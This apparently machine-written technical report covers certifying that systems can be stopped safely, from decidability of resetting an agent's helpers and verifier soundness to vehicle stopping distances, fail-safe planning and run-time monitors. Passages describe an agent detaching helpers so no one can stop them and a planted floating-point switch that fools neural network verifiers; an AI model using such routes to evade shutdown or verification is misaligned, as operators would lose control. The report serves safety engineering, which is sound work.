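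The computation required is Ackermannian, meaning that in the worst case it grows like the Ackermann function, faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. One common version of that function gives a number with 19,729 digits for the inputs 4 and 2.

Checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one. A positive witness consists of an invariant set that contains the starting states and a finite list of action sequences. From any state in the set, repeating the first sequence some number of times, then the second, and so on, must lead to H. For example, suppose an agent can start helpers without limit, and the operator can stop them one at a time. The set of all states and the single action "stop one helper" are a complete witness that the agent can always get back to zero helpers, even though there are infinitely many states.

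Now suppose we add an action that detaches a helper, after which nobody can stop that helper. The negative witness is the run "start, detach" and the set of states with at least one detached helper. The system can't leave that set, and no state in it counts as reset.

The checker turns a positive witness into a formula of *Presburger arithmetic*, the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Deciding such a formula takes at most triple-exponential time, which is slow but far below Ackermannian. Jančar and Leroux note that the size of a witness is another issue. A home-space also shows only that the reset remains possible. In the example, the backup controller can force the reset only if the agent can't start new helpers faster than the controller stops them.

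Some useful invariants take little computation to find and check. *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2025) describes *semiflows*, which are weights for the places such that no action changes the weighted total of tokens. Semiflows can be found by solving a system of linear equations, and checking one takes a single equation per action. For example, if starting a helper takes a token from a pool of five free slots and stopping one puts it back, the number of free slots plus the number of running helpers is always five. At most five helpers can therefore run at once, and if nothing can start new ones during the shutdown, five stops are enough to end them all.

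### Arbitrary programs

No algorithm can answer such questions for every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard argument for AI systems. If a verifier could decide, for any system, whether all its outputs are acceptable, someone could build a system that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so the verifier would be wrong about that system. This result is a case of Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

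A real computer has finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but a machine with only a megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 states. Melo and colleagues point out that verifying one computer this way would take a much larger one.

The theorem still leaves room for certification. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably all at once. Certifying a fallback doesn't require completeness. The tool can sometimes fail to find a certificate, as long as the checker never accepts a false claim. In an example from Namjoshi and Zuck, the certificate that a program halts is the number of steps it takes, and the checker runs the program for that many steps. Checking such a number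 is trivial, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether one exists.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that engineers should build systems from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, but loops break this guarantee. A language model produces text until it outputs an end marker, which may never happen, so developers cap the length. An agent then calls the model in a loop of its own, which needs another cap. They propose a global step counter that eventually forces the whole system into one of a few final states that no input can make it leave. They suggest about 2⁵ of these states, few enough for human specialists to analyse each one.

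Such a counter is a rank, because the number of steps left falls at every step by construction, whatever the agent does. That part of the certificate needs no separate proof, but the final states still have to be safe. If the limit is a million steps and an operator wants a stop after ten, the counter won't halt the system for another 999,990, so the system still needs a backup controller that can act sooner. Melo and colleagues concede that halting doesn't make a system aligned with human intentions. It only makes the question of alignment decidable, which is a weaker result than the title of the 2025 version suggests.

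### Errors in the checker

A checker can be small enough to verify completely. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* includes one for sorting, which takes the original list, the sorted list and a record of where each item went. It is 14 lines of pseudocode, runs in time proportional to the length of the list, and has a formal proof. A checker for the toy robot wouldn't need to be much longer. When a certificate involves more complicated formulas, though, the checker may have to call a general-purpose solver, and solvers have bugs. One remedy is to check the same certificate with several solvers.

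Checking a learned barrier function requires a neural network verifier, which is a large and highly optimised program. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to make one such verifier, Marabou, produce proofs. Marabou looks for a counterexample by splitting the problem into cases according to which neurons output zero. In each final case, only linear constraints remain. By *Farkas's lemma*, if linear constraints contradict one another, some weighted combination of them gives an obvious contradiction. For example, adding x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 gives x + y ≤ 4, and subtracting this from x + y ≥ 5 gives 0 ≥ 1. The proof is a tree of cases with a list of weights at the end of each branch, and the checker only has to multiply and add.

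In the evaluation, the checker rejected the weights at 77 branch ends, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. The checker is meant to catch such errors, but the proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before proof production begins. A mistake there could go unnoticed.

The original checker was an unverified C++ program. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) reimplemented it in Imandra, a combined programming language and theorem prover, and replaced rounded numbers with exact ones, which made the checker slower. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) then added a formal proof of the checker's core, including its use of Farkas's lemma. Its developers believe it is the first checker of its kind with such a proof.

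This trouble is worth taking because verifiers can have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of small networks trained so that counterexamples exist but the usual search methods don't find them. A verifier that reports no counterexample is therefore probably wrong. The collection exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou 2023. The annual contest for such tools has since adopted it, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

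*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that verifiers which correctly bound a network's exact mathematical result can still fail to bound what the deployed network computes. Computers usually store real numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

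To demonstrate this, they built sums of this kind into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The sums act as a switch that detects the computer's precision or order of addition and then corrupts the output. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The result of another version, run on a graphics processor, depended on whether the network processed one image at a time or ten. All eight verifiers they tested missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches.

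These were deliberate attacks, and an honest engineer's network is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. But a certificate is supposed to be good evidence even when it comes from someone the recipient doesn't trust, and that person could plant such a switch.

Szász and colleagues point out that the simpler methods become reliable if the deployed computer always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order, precision and rounding exactly. They don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. Another option is to analyse the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) finds that general software verifiers can reason about exact floating-point behaviour, but can't yet handle the scale of the problem. Research on the gap continued with the preprint *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*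 (2026).

Engineers can often avoid the problem for a fallback. The learned part of the system can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that the certificate covers every action that part is permitted to take. The backup controller and the test for membership in I can then use whole numbers or *fixed-point* arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. Engineers can add that limit to the required stopping distance as a margin.

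## Proving that a vehicle or robot can stop safely

### Stopping distance

The barrier function x − v²/2a in the previous section describes brakes that act instantly. Real brakes act after a delay, because a sensor has to register the obstacle, software has to process the reading, and the brakes have to build up force. If the delay is δ, a vehicle at speed v travels vδ before it starts to slow down, so its stopping distance is

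d = vδ + v²/2a.

A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s² needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m. On a wet road with worn tyres it might manage only 3 m/s², and it then needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m. Suppose its sensors reliably detect obstacles up to 40 m ahead. A checker can accept the claim that the car always stops before a stationary obstacle at 6 m/s², but not at 3 m/s². Setting d to 40 m and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the claim holds on the wet road, about 14.1 m/s. (The exact value is nearer 14.06, and a certificate has to round down.)

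Both constants must be worst-case values. δ is the longest delay that can occur, and a is the guaranteed deceleration, the lowest that the brakes deliver in any conditions the certificate covers. If the certificate covers both wet and dry roads, the car must either always drive as though the road were wet or have a reliable way to detect whether it is, and the detector then becomes part of the trusted base.

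A proof that a robot brakes can leave out the distance it needs to stop. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. A small separate program monitors the data from its laser scanner, and the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The researchers used a model checker to verify that the program meets this requirement. This is a strong result about the program, but whether the robot comes to rest within those 5 cm depends on its speed. If the brakes took a tenth of a second to engage and then slowed the robot at 5 m/s², it could travel at no more than about 0.36 m/s to stop within that distance.

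### Keeping a stop in reserve

A car in traffic replans several times a second among moving obstacles, and a collision-free plan can still be unsafe. For example, a five-second plan might end with the car at full speed two metres behind a parked lorry, where no new plan could prevent a crash.

The remedy is to end every plan in a stop. Suppose a car is following a plan to drive for one second and then brake to a halt. During that second, it looks for a new plan to drive for another second before braking. If it finds and verifies one in time, it keeps driving. If it doesn't, perhaps because a pedestrian has appeared or the planning software has crashed, it brakes at the end of the first second, as the old plan specified. The car can still stop safely because it is where the old plan expected it to be, and the verification covered everything that other road users could do in the meantime. If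 the verification had covered only their most likely movements, someone could now be in the car's path.

Magdici and Althoff proposed a planner of this kind in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Pek and Althoff give the argument as a proof by induction in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2021). The car starts at a standstill, where staying put is a verified stop. If it can't verify its next plan, it completes the verified plan it is already following, including the stop, and remains safe. In the terms of the previous section, the stored plan is part of the state, and the invariant set I consists of the states whose stored plan still works.

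Their method accepts an intended path from any planner, including a learned one. It calculates the regions that other road users could legally occupy and finds the last point on the path from which a safe way out is still guaranteed. It attaches a *fail-safe trajectory*, a verified emergency manoeuvre, at that point. Starting this manoeuvre as late as possible avoids needless braking.

The manoeuvre has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient computation of invariably safe states for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, call the set of such states an *invariably safe set*. Based on traffic rules, they count a car standing still behind a stopped vehicle as safe, then work backwards to the states from which the car can reach that position without a collision. This is the same backward search that finds a certificate for a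 finite model.

Computing the whole set takes too long in traffic, so they use two subsets described by simple formulas. One contains the states from which the car can brake in time, and the other those from which it can swerve into a free lane. With the settings of their later test car (4 m/s² of braking, 8 m/s² sideways and a 0.3 s delay for either), braking for a stationary obstacle from 15 m/s takes 32.6 m, while swerving takes only 18.5 m. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving.

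Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW, using foam dummies and simulated road users. For some drives they wrote a malicious planner that chose random speeds and weaved. The car avoided a collision every time. In three of the scenarios, verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

They also replayed recordings of a human driver in commuter traffic near Munich to see how often the method would have intervened. In the drive with the most interventions, it verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations, or 98.36%. Their percentages imply that 47 of the other 101 interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. The remaining 54 were false alarms, most of them caused by right-of-way rules missing from the model. In about a quarter of the false alarms, the solver failed to find a manoeuvre that existed. Such a failure makes the ride less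 comfortable but no less safe, because the car falls back on its previous stop. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%.

A planner can adjust a plan that fails verification instead of rejecting it. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) shifts the intended acceleration step by step towards that of the stored emergency stop until the combination passes. A gentler emergency stop is more comfortable but takes more room, so the car needs it more often.

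The preprint *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same rule to traffic that the car can't see. The car may follow a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step whatever other road users do. The proof assumes that the car starts with a safe plan and that the regions calculated for other road users contain everywhere they could go. In practice the planner uses traffic rules to limit these regions, so the proof depends on people obeying those rules.

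### What the proof assumes about other people

If a car had to stay safe against everything other drivers could physically do, it could hardly ever leave its parking space. Pek and Althoff (2018) therefore assume that other vehicles keep a safe distance, don't reverse in a lane, change only into lanes with the same direction of travel, and don't speed up while someone overtakes them. They also assume that these vehicles have a known maximum acceleration and stop accelerating at a set speed. Engineers can drop an assumption, but doing so enlarges the regions other vehicles could occupy and shrinks the safe set.

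The paper also places imaginary stationary obstacles at the edge of the sensors' view, so that the car can always stop within the distance it sees. On a single-track road, an oncoming driver who follows the same rule also needs room to stop, so each can use only half the visible distance. In the earlier example, with 40 m of view and 6 m/s² of braking, the limit would be about 12.7 m/s.

The guarantee no longer holds if another driver breaks the rules, for example by cutting in or running into the back of a queue. Pek and Althoff then claim only that they can show someone else broke the law and is to blame. Pek told the news site Inverse that the car is "100 percent safe against legal safety". This doesn't cover someone who drives into it on purpose.

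Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes the link with blame explicit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Each rule pairs a condition with a *proper response*. When one car follows another, the condition concerns the minimum gap

d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/2b − w²/2c,

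or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to α during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at c at most. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a self-driving car that finds itself closer than this brakes until it has restored the gap or come to a stop. If the car is too close both lengthways and sideways, it responds in whichever direction became unsafe last, as the preprint *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) describes.

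If the obstacle is stationary and the vehicle doesn't accelerate during the response time, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance. The preprint *Hermes Seal* (2026) uses this version for a car approaching a stop sign, with a required distance of 25.6 m. The car produces a cryptographic proof that it is keeping this distance, and another vehicle can check the proof without learning the car's exact speed or position.

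The term w²/2c is the front car's assumed stopping distance. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, α = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 25.7 m. If the front car hits a bridge pillar and stops instantly, the rear car needs 39.75 m, so at the minimum gap it would crash despite following the rule.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other people's common sense and for lacking a formal specification. The first criticism also applies to their own method, but it lists its assumptions explicitly and engineers can change them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly addresses the second. It formalises RSS for motion along a lane in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, proves the absence of collisions, and translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial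 Interactions* (2025) objects to how RSS assigns blame, because a driver who departs from the proper response may be helping someone else.

A delivery robot on a pavement can't expect pedestrians to follow a highway code. The usual requirement for such robots is *passive safety*, which means that the robot is at rest before any collision happens. The robot doesn't need to predict where people will go, only to know how fast they can approach. If that speed is V, the robot has to start braking at a distance of

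vδ + v²/2a + V(δ + v/a).

A robot moving at 4 miles per hour, with 0.5 g of braking and a delay of 0.2 s, needs about 1.8 m to stop before a person walking towards it at 2 m/s reaches it, and about 3.5 m if the person runs at 5 m/s. Passive safety requires only that the robot be stopped before any collision, so it may still stop right in front of a cyclist. *Passive friendly safety* also requires it to leave others enough room to avoid it, so, unlike passive safety, it depends on assumptions about their reactions and brakes. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer proved both properties for a model of a ground robot in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013).

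### Stopping in a tight space

Indoors, a robot may need to stop in a particular place, such as a bay just beyond a doorway. The preprint *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a planner called GeoDiff that produces a certificate with each plan. The checker accepts a plan if it meets two conditions. First, the robot's whole body must stay clear of obstacles, both along the route and during emergency braking from any point where the plan permits it. Second, every position, heading and speed the robot might have after its final stop must lie inside the user's original goal. An emergency stop before the goal only has to be safe. The same plan must meet both conditions for every error within the stated limits.

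The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

1. The modelled shape, movements and starting positions include the real ones.
2. Steering errors, delays and braking stay within their stated limits.
3. The map marks all the space that anything may occupy until the map expires.
4. Errors that the proof treats as shared really have a common cause.
5. The checker's rounding and geometric tests are sound.
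6. Every movement and every stop finishes within a known time, before the map expires.

The third serves the same purpose as traffic rules on the road. If somebody may walk through the room, the map must mark everywhere they could reach.

The fourth avoids the problem that interval methods have with repeated variables. Suppose a robot and a wall are nominally one unit apart. A shared position error shifts both by up to 0.3, and each also has a separate error, one of up to 0.08 and the other of up to 0.07. The shared error cancels, so the gap is between 0.85 and 1.15. Treating the shared error as two independent ones gives a range from 0.25 to 1.75, which could easily make the proof fail in a narrow doorway.

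Zheng and colleagues derived their main test from floor plans. A rectangular robot, 0.90 by 0.62 m, has to pass through a doorway, turn through a right angle and stop within 5 cm of its target, and the planner has 15 seconds. GeoDiff certified 61 of 139 tasks, while a baseline that applies the same stopping condition certified 44. The gain comes from reusing repeated calculations and from slightly shifting final stops that narrowly miss the goal. When the planner had only 5 seconds, GeoDiff certified 20 tasks, two fewer than a version that didn't shift the stops.

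An external planner, Smac Lattice, found routes for 119 of the 139 tasks, but only 13 of them led to a certificate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that planner, because a converter first replaced the ends of its routes with a short straight section. A rejection also means only that the checker didn't receive a proof in time, not that the route is dangerous. Even so, a planner's high success rate at finding routes may be very weak evidence that the robot can stop.

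The certificates also don't protect a robot that departs from the certified movements. In simulations, Zheng and colleagues had a controller follow the certified routes without reproducing the movements exactly, and it collided twice in 710 runs, both times on the same task. Conventional navigation software collided 36 times in the same number of runs, so the certified routes may well have helped even without the guarantee.

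### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

All these proofs treat a stationary vehicle as safe, or at least blameless, which isn't always right. On a motorway, a driver at 33 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 127 m to stop. If fog limits the view to 100 m, that driver will hit a car that has stopped in the lane. The law may well blame the driver behind, but that doesn't protect the passengers of the stopped car.

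The safe action for a robot halfway across a level crossing is to keep going. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* covers similar stretches for overtaking cars. It divides a plan at a *point of no return* and a *point of guaranteed arrival*. Between the two, the usual guarantee of lasting safety doesn't hold, so the planner keeps this part as short as it can. A robot one metre long that crosses 10 m of railway at 4 miles per hour is on the tracks for about six seconds. It can wait until it has enough time to get across, but if its motor fails on the way, changing its route won't help. The Coco robot that a train hit in Miami, after what its owner called a hardware failure, was in this position. Certifying such a crossing requires either assuming that the drive keeps working for six seconds or requiring a second means of moving the robot.

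An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to end in a landing. If it can glide nine metres for every metre of height it loses, then from 1,000 m it can reach any runway within 9 km in still air. The recoverable set is then the states with a suitable landing place in range, after allowing a margin for wind and turns. Take-off already has a point of no return, a speed called V₁ that pilots determine beforehand. Up to V₁ they can still abort and stop on the remaining runway, and above it they continue even if an engine fails.

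A vehicle can also do harm by trying to stop somewhere safer. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour.

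The taxi was moving to get clear of the road, which is the condition this report's table gives for a stopped vehicle. A proof based on a model that leaves out people under vehicles would have shown this manoeuvre to be safe. The requirement also needs a condition that nobody is under or touching the vehicle, and the model has to record when the vehicle can't determine this.

Waymo's taxis had a different problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to the company's account, published a few days later, the taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some taxis waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually instructed the fleet to pull over and park.

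Waiting for an answer is a reasonable fallback for one taxi. If a fleet sends 100 requests a minute and the staff can answer 60, however, then after half an hour 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes 20 minutes. A proof about a single taxi would miss this, because it would assume that an answer arrives within seconds. Either the model has to include the whole fleet, or each taxi needs a way to clear the junction without help. (An attacker who can trigger stops could also choose where they happen, which a later section discusses.)

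### Ranking the places to stop

The industry uses a *minimal risk manoeuvre* to bring a vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International's standard J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. This is weaker than a guarantee of a safe stop, since the remaining risk may still be considerable. Engineers rank the places to stop, for example a car park first, then the hard shoulder, the slow lane and finally the current lane.

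The ranking fits the inductive argument well. The car keeps a verified plan for stopping in its own lane while it looks for a way to stop on the shoulder, and drops the first plan only after verifying the second. A car that has lost its long-range sensors can still drive to a lay-by 300 m away if it first slows to a speed at which its remaining sensors suffice. The ranking has to depend on the situation, though. After a collision with a person, for example, staying in place should usually rank first.

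Robots use similar ladders. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a system that checks behaviours in order of preference and carries out the first one that passes. The last behaviour on the list is an emergency one, such as stopping, which doesn't have to pass, so the system always has something to do. For certification, however, this emergency behaviour is the part that most needs a proof.

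In the company preprint *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) require that proof in advance. Their sequence of fallbacks begins with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for every state in which the robot may operate. Stopping distances differ between robots, so each robot needs its own verification. If stopping isn't enough, the robot reverses to the last state in which it had a permitted action, then replans, and finally asks a human for help. Reversing also needs a proof, because moving after a stop can be more dangerous than staying still, as the Cruise collision showed. Zhong, Liu and Wang also want developers to report how often robots use these fallbacks, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but does no useful work.

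### Software agents

A software agent has no momentum, and an operator can kill its process almost instantly. But if the agent is moving customer records to a new database, killing it after it copies them and before it deletes the originals leaves duplicates. If it deletes the originals first, killing it between the two steps leaves records missing. The equivalent of a safe place to stop is a point where no operation is half finished.

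Kramer and Magee defined this idea precisely in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (1990), which is about replacing parts of a distributed system while it runs. They call a component *passive* if it has no unfinished transaction of its own and won't start another, but still answers requests from others. It is *quiescent* if it also isn't answering a request and no other component will send it one. An operator can then remove it without interrupting a transaction.

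If a component stops answering immediately, another component waiting for its reply in the middle of a transaction may never finish. The operator therefore first makes the component passive, along with every other component that could send it work, directly or through intermediaries. Once all their transactions have finished, the component is quiescent. For an agent, this means preventing its helpers and scheduled jobs from starting anything new, while keeping the services they depend on running until the current work is done.

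Kramer and Magee's guarantee that stopping takes a finite time assumes that every transaction finishes within a limited time and that whoever started it learns that it has finished. This time is like a vehicle's stopping distance, and limiting the size of an agent's operations shortens it, as a speed limit does. An agent moving 10,000 records at 50 per second may take 200 seconds to stop if the whole move is one transaction, but at most 10 seconds if each batch of 500 is a separate transaction.

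An agent that calls an outside service may wait indefinitely for the reply, which breaks the assumption. A time limit ends the wait, but the agent may not know whether the service carried out the request. The operator can no longer let the operation finish and has to roll back whatever part of it happened.

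## Monitoring at run time and switching to the backup controller

The proofs in the previous section show which states a vehicle can still stop safely from. Something also has to trigger the stop while the vehicle is in one of those states. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts. The main controller runs the vehicle in normal operation and need not be verified. The backup controller is simple and verified. The monitor passes on the main controller's commands as long as the backup controller could still take over afterwards, and otherwise switches to the backup controller.

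The main controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Systems of this kind are called "run-time assurance" systems.

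The safety proof covers the monitor, the backup controller and a model of the machine. It doesn't depend on any assumptions about the main controller, so developers can retrain a neural network every week without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. If the backup has to brake a car every few seconds, the car is safe but not very useful. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the Boeing 777 applies the idea to software by running a complex flight controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

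### How early the monitor has to switch

The monitor can leave the main controller in charge only if the present state is recoverable and so is every state the system could reach before the backup controller can next take over, whatever the main controller does in the meantime. This is the second condition on a certificate from an earlier section, that every permitted action leads to a state in I. The monitor makes the condition true by controlling which actions are permitted.

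The car in the previous section needs 26.25 m to stop from 15 m/s. Suppose its monitor runs every 0.1 s and the main controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². By the next check, the car may have travelled 1.51 m and reached 15.2 m/s, and it would then need 26.85 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to trigger the stop as soon as the free distance falls below 1.51 + 26.85 m, or about 28.4 m.

That figure assumes that the car stops accelerating the moment the monitor switches. The RSS formula assumes that the car may keep accelerating for the half second before its brakes take hold, which increases the distance to about 31.2 m. If the monitor checked only once per second, the distance would be 48.6 m even with no acceleration after the switch, which exceeds the 40 m range of this car's sensors.

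A monitor can also miss a change that happens between two checks. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) sorts a car's states into four levels of risk, called "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The main controller drives while the state is "safer", and the backup controller takes over when the state drops to "safe". The car may pass through "unsafe" while it recovers, but it must never reach "bad". For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the level depends on how much room it has beyond its braking distance, measured in seconds of travel at its current speed.

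Suppose the levels begin at margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds. A car at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² has a braking distance of 6.25 m, so at 9.25 m from the crossing it is only just "safer". If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the monitor checks every 0.1 s, then at the next check the car is 8.24 m from the crossing, moving at 10.2 m/s, and already "unsafe". It has skipped the level that was supposed to trigger the backup controller.

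The strictest of Nigam and Talcott's three conditions on the sampling time rules this out by allowing at most one change of level between checks. This condition is hard to prove automatically, so they also define weaker ones, one of which lets the state move no farther than a neighbouring level between checks. They prove that any of the three, combined with a recovery condition that covers a single period, guarantees a return to "safer" within a fixed time and without passing through "bad". To check a scenario, they use the Maude language to turn it into constraints, which the general-purpose solver Z3 then solves.

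Nigam and Talcott's first definition of the levels made recovery hard to prove, because all the margins shrink to zero as the car stops. They fixed this by counting any very slow or very distant car as "safer". RSS distinguishes only between a sufficient gap and an insufficient one, which leaves no intermediate level at which to switch, so they added levels based on response times of one, two and three sampling periods. A car in the "safer" level can then misjudge its risk at two checks in a row before it breaks the RSS rule.

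The monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the main controller. If it switches back as soon as the danger has passed, the main controller may cause the same danger again, and the system then switches rapidly between the two controllers, which can wear out its actuators. One remedy is to *latch* the backup controller, which keeps it in control until a further condition holds. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. SOTER, a programming framework for robots that Desai, Ghosh and colleagues presented in 2019, uses two nested sets of states. It switches to the backup controller if the system could leave the larger set within two monitoring periods, and switches back only when the system is inside the smaller one.

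A proof sets the latest time at which the monitor may switch, but the earliest often depends on what people will accept. One pilot told the developers of Auto GCAS that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from this that pilots wouldn't mind an automatic recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

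They also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". Auto GCAS doesn't act during landings or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can switch it off. These exceptions are sensible, but the fallback isn't available in any of those states, so a certificate would have to list them among its assumptions to be accurate.

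### Looking up the answer or simulating it

The monitor can check in two ways whether the backup controller will still work after the next action. The first uses a precomputed set of recoverable states. In the toy robot's corridor, the monitor computes the state the proposed action would lead to and compares d with v(v − 1)/2.

The second is to simulate the backup controller from that next state. If the main controller's action in (6, 3) is to hold the speed, the next state is (3, 3), from which the simulated robot brakes to a stop just in front of the wall, so the monitor allows the action. Holding the speed in (5, 3) would lead to (2, 3), from which the simulated robot hits the wall on its second tick of braking, so the monitor brakes instead. This method requires knowing in advance only that a robot at rest stays at rest. Hobbs and colleagues call such a small, known safe set a *backup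 set*, and the simulation extends it to all the states from which the backup controller can reach it.

A precomputed set makes the run-time check very quick, but the set may be impossible to compute. A table for a machine with six state variables, each with 100 possible values, has 10¹² entries. Formulas avoid the table, but the ones engineers can find often leave out many safe states. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, since a new obstacle only changes the input to the next simulation.

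A simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, and it checks only separate points along the path. At 15 m/s, a time step of 0.1 s leaves gaps of 1.5 m between points, which is enough to miss a bollard. Hobbs and colleagues consider sampled points good enough for most practical purposes, but a proof needs a smaller step or a safety margin that covers the gaps.

Many systems combine the two methods. Computing a larger backup set in advance shortens the simulations that the monitor has to run. Simulation also lets engineers use an unverified backup controller, because the monitor checks each trajectory before relying on it. If the next trajectory fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed, like the car with a stored plan for stopping.

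### Three ways to use a simulated backup

*Backup control barrier functions* never hand over control completely. At each step:

1. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state for a fixed time.
2. It finds the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the backup set. This smallest margin is the barrier function h.
3. It works out how each possible command would change the margins along the path, and rules out commands that would make any of them fall too fast. As before, "too fast" means faster than α times the margin.
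4. Of the remaining commands, it chooses the one closest to what the main controller wanted.

For a robot braking in a straight line towards a wall, the smallest margin is the distance left when it stops, x − v²/2a, which is the barrier function from an earlier section. Here, though, the computer calculates the margin at each step, so nobody has to find a formula. The result is usually a gentle correction, and the backup controller itself never drives the robot.

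*Model predictive shielding* uses a pass-or-fail check before each control period. The monitor simulates the main controller for one period, then the backup controller for as long as it should need to reach the backup set. If the whole path is safe and ends in the set, the main controller keeps control for that period. If not, the backup controller takes over. It can do so safely because the previous check found a safe path from the current state to the backup set.

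*Gatekeeper* runs the same simulation with many different switching times. It might try ten seconds of the main controller followed by the backup, then 9.9 seconds, and so on, and it keeps the latest switching time that passes. Between searches, it counts down the time the main controller has left.

For example, suppose a delivery robot's backup controller simply brakes. When the robot reaches the edge of the tracks at a level crossing, model predictive shielding checks whether it could drive for another 0.1 s and then stop safely. It would stop on the tracks, so the robot never crosses. Gatekeeper also checks whether the robot could drive for eight seconds and then stop safely. By then it would be on the far side, so it can cross.

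For about six of those seconds, however, the robot could not brake safely. The fallback is now the whole stored plan, including the part the main controller proposed, and whatever carries out that plan belongs to the trusted base. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a version that keeps following the last accepted plan if no new one passes, and proves that the system stays safe for all future time if it starts with a valid plan. This rule matters if the planner proposes a different route while the robot is on the tracks, because all the new combinations might fail the check while the old plan still takes the robot across.

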